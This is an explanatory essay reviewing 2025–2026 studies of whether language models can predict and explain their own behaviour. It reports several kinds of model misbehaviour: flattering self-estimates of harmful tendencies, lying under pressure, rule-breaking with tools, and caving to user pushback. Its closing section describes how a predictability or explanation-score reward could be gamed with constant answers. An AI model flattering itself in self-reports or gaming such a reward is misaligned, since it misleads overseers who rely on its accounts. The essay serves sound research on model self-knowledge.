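The highest scores are less impressive than they look, because the best constant reply to a yes/no question is right at least half the time. Against that baseline, 49.8 per cent for predicting the second character may show more self-knowledge than 60.7 per cent for predicting odd or even.

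Negated probes, which reverse the correct reply, would also expose a constant predictor. Another method is to score predictions by correlation, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked models how often they would behave in a certain way under various conditions, then measured how often the models did. A model that forecasts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

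Blandfort and Pawar found models that made constant predictions. One of their tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0 per cent for every subject. Average error would have penalised this less, since a model that gives in 2 per cent of the time in every subject is only 2 percentage points off if it always predicts zero. Blandfort and Pawar also left out cases in which a model's behaviour hardly varied, because no method could have ranked those conditions meaningfully.

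*Looking Inward* also tests whether a model can predict how often it will give different answers. The experimenters sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions for each prompt, at a setting that lets the model vary its replies. If the model answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time. For second characters, Llama 70B's average gap between predicted and actual frequency fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after fine-tuning on itself, while GPT-4o's predictions of it were off by 21.3. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because the training examples contained only the most likely reply, not its frequency. But Llama 70B did worse on ethical stances, where its gap was 25.3 points after fine-tuning, compared with 24.8 before and 19.5 for GPT-4o's predictions of it.

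### Narrower behaviour is easier to predict

Fine-tuning a model to predict itself changes the same weights that produce its answers. If the answers become more uniform, the model's predictions can improve without it gaining any self-knowledge. In the animal example, the fine-tuned model might answer "cat" 90 times, "bear" 5 times and "bat" 5 times. Always replying "a" would then be right 95 times instead of 70. This would be a mild form of the collapse that can occur in networks trained to match their own outputs.

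The training in *Looking Inward* doesn't directly reward a model for giving more uniform answers, because the answers it learns to predict were collected beforehand and stay fixed, much as they would with a stop-gradient. The model's answers may still shift as a side effect, and the experimenters did observe a small shift. They therefore trained the second model on the answers the first gave after its own fine-tuning, so the second model had, if anything, more accurate information than the first.

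Comparing two models also guards against this explanation, since uniform answers are easier for both to predict. The experimenters corrected for uniformity more directly by discarding test cases with common answers until the answers were as varied after training as before. In the example, keeping only 12 of the 95 cases with the reply "a" would bring its share back to about 70 per cent.

They applied this correction to an experiment that deliberately changed a model's behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked GPT-4o to predict anything. They then checked, on new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, whether its self-predictions matched the old answer or the new one.

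| Property | Predictions that match the old answer | Predictions that match the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| One of the listed options | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| Average across properties | 21.7% | 35.4% |

Corrected for variety, the averages were 21.3 and 36.3 per cent, so narrower behaviour doesn't explain the result. A predictor that had memorised facts about the old GPT-4o would have shown the opposite pattern.

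GPT-4 also predicted its own changed answers well, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B did so less reliably. When Llama 70B's answer changed on the question about listed options, 69.6 per cent of its predictions still matched the old answer. The experimenters also noticed that models lost the ability to predict themselves when trained on many more than 1,000 of the new answers.

Two sets of answers can be equally varied without being equally hard to predict. A model that always repeats the last animal in the sequence gives varied answers, but anyone who spots the rule can predict them all. *Looking Inward* argues that a more capable second model would have spotted such a rule, and the second models still predicted the answers less accurately than the first model did.

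Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. Training could improve a model's predictions of the recorded behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours.

### Where self-prediction fails

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own answer fell from 61.6 per cent for the first word to 15.1 for the second and 8.6 for the third. We would expect this drop if a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then extracting the requested property, as *Looking Inward* suggests. The first word is available almost immediately, but the third depends on the two before it, and the model has to work out all three before it writes anything.

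Longer answers were even harder to predict. The experimenters asked models to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a text, and whether a film review would be favourable. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They did no better at predicting whether their answer would be correct or whether the user's opinion would sway it.

Training models to predict their own short answers didn't help with most of these tasks. GPT-4o scored between 47 and 55 per cent on detecting two kinds of bias in its answers and on judging whether they were correct, with or without the training. The training also didn't consistently change how well copies of a model coordinated with each other. It raised the score from 0.26 to 0.41 on a task where the model predicts its own next words, but that task closely resembles the training.

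A model's success at predicting the second character of its own answer is little help in determining whether it would lie to a customer over a long conversation.

### Would a near copy do as well?

*Looking Inward* concludes that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information that an outsider can't get from examples of their behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point to another possible explanation. The two models in each comparison had different training data and different habits, so a model may predict itself better simply because it is more similar to itself than the other model is. An identical twin might likewise predict someone's choices better than a stranger who had studied that person for years, without having any access to the person's thoughts.

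Song and colleagues compared models with near copies of themselves. They tested 21 models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including versions of one model that differed only in the random values training started from. None had been trained to predict its own answers.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail that makes one of them ungrammatical. Song and colleagues measured each model's preference in two ways:

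- The direct preference is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model gives to each sentence as a piece of text.
- The stated preference comes from a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" It is the difference between the log probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

Averaging over both orders removes a constant solution, because a model that favours the reply "1" by the same amount in each order has a stated preference of zero.

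If models had privileged access, model A's stated preferences should match A's direct preferences better than they match a near copy's. Song and colleagues found no such difference on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to allow a test. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. More similar models predicted one another somewhat better, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The result was the same when models were asked which of two words better continues a text, on four datasets of 1,000 items each, including random word sequences that have no correct continuation.

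The models could understand the questions, since their grammatical judgements were well above chance by both methods, and the largest models did better when asked than when measured directly. Song and colleagues conclude that a model uses different knowledge to answer questions about language than it uses to produce language.

This result conflicts less with *Looking Inward* than it seems to, because both studies found little sign of self-knowledge in models without special training. In *Looking Inward*, only GPT-4o did better before fine-tuning than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. Song and colleagues also measured something different, since a model's probability for a sentence isn't an answer to a question. A model that gives a sentence a high probability and then calls it ungrammatical hasn't mispredicted any of its answers.

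Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuned models have an advantage, and neither study ran the experiment that would settle it. One could fine-tune a near copy of Llama 70B on Llama 70B's answers and see whether it predicts them as well as Llama 70B does. If it does, similarity explains the advantage. The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour needs the same control, because a near copy trained on the same 1,000 answers might change in the same way. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or other settings might still show introspection.

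### A theory of AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar asked each model how often it would behave in a given way, and also how often "capable AI agents in general" would. Their nine evaluations cover behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning.

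The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models predicted better when they saw the exact questions, but removing the mention of themselves from the question did not make their predictions worse. The average of other models' predictions about themselves even fitted a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did, though this comparison is slightly unfair because averaging cancels some random errors. In a fairer comparison, a single model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than that of other models by only 0.02.

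A model can show special knowledge of itself only where it differs from other models. If r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise, the model-specific share is estimated as 1 − (r/c)². If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. Blandfort and Pawar's estimates ranged from about 0.04, for which subjects a model finds hard, to about 0.97, for whether agents keep to a policy.

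The negative result is most informative at the upper end of this range. On the two tests of agents' policy violations, models shown the exact questions did somewhat better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). Taken alone, this would look like self-knowledge. But the average of other models' predictions about themselves did just as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. (In these tests the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, so the low scores may also reflect how hard it is to foresee the rest.)

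The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. When a high rate of a behavior was harmful, models estimated their own rate as 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

Blandfort and Pawar argue that earlier studies of what models say about themselves lacked a baseline that doesn't query the model. In their own data, averaging the other models' measured behaviour gave a correlation of 0.53, more than twice that of the best self-prediction. This criticism applies only in part to *Looking Inward*, which included other models as predictors and trained them for the task. The studies also test different kinds of self-prediction. A model might work out one short answer internally and report its second character,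 but it can't run through the many long episodes that determine its rate of rule-breaking before it replies.

### Explanations that help others predict

The most favourable recent evidence comes from a study of models' explanations, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). In it, 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made yes/no judgements and explained them. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted, with and without seeing the explanation, how the first model would judge a similar patient who differed in at most two features.

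The score compares the gain in accuracy with the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If the predictors are right 75 per cent of the time without the explanation and 84 per cent with it, the score is 0.09/0.25, or 36 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 per cent.

Plausible reasoning from any source might have helped the predictors, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same judgement. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families. The difference ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5 (35.9 against 31.7 per cent). Mayne and colleagues interpret this as privileged self-knowledge.

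The advantage is consistent but small. If the predictors start from 75 per cent accuracy, GPT-5's advantage is about one extra correct prediction in a hundred. Explanations from other families provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's view that most of the content of a model's explanations of itself applies to other models too. The results also don't answer Song and colleagues' objection, because every replacement came from a different family rather than from a near copy. For models that reason before answering, some of the advantage may come from reasoning that wasn't available to the other explainers. Gemma 3, which doesn't reason in this way, still had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

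The average also hides serious failures, since between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

### What counts as introspection

Some of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the advantage reported in *Looking Inward* meets the condition of privileged access, but they also require the model to represent its own internal states as such. They argue that a model that predicts its answer by working out the answer needn't represent anything about itself.

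That further condition matters for claims about self-awareness, but not for whether self-predictions are correct.

Singh and colleagues studied models' reports about their internal states rather than about their answers. They found that a model could have passed one earlier test of introspection by reading the prompt, without examining itself. In that test, the model had to classify how strongly it held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt claimed that the capital was Rome. The correct labels came from the model's internal activity, but a simple classifier that saw only the initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the model or better. With Gemma 3, the classifier was right 57 per cent of the time on one version of the task, compared with 48 per cent for the model.

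In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic ran another test, in which he added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models. The models sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues object that a model might only be detecting that something is unusual. They tried the test on four other models and added cases in which an unusual prompt, rather than a change to internal activity, pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in these cases too. This weakens the general argument for introspection but doesn't directly refute Lindsey's result, because researchers outside Anthropic can't run the experiment on the models he used.

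### If the forecast stays in the conversation

All these experiments separate the forecast from the behaviour it concerns, so none tests whether a model makes its own forecast come true. *Looking Inward* comes closest: after the model answers a multiple-choice question, the user asks whether it would change its answer if the user said the answer was wrong and asked, "Are you sure?"

If the user then actually said this in the same conversation, the model could read its forecast before responding. A model that always did what it had forecast would be right whether it had said yes or no. The question would be self-confirming, as it is for the robot whose arm moves as it predicts.

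Experimenters could measure how strongly a forecast affects the model's later answer by writing the forecast themselves. Suppose the model changes its answer 80 per cent of the time after a forecast that it will, and 30 per cent of the time after a forecast that it won't. If it forecasts a change with probability p, it changes its answer with probability 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.3 + 0.5p. Its forecasts are right on average only if these two probabilities are equal, which happens when p is 0.6. Comparing a forecast from one conversation with behaviour in another can't reveal the forecast's effect.

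None of the five studies rewards a model for behaving predictably, either. Such a reward would encourage constant answers. For example, a model that varies between "cat", "bear" and "bat" could stop answering "bear", and its forecast that the second character will be "a" would then always be right.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that their score could serve as a training incentive, but used alone it would have the same weakness. A model might diagnose heart disease in every patient and explain, "I give everyone this diagnosis." If the predictors made some mistakes without the explanation and none with it, the model would score 100 per cent. The score measures whether others can predict the diagnoses, so a trainer would also have to reward correct diagnoses.
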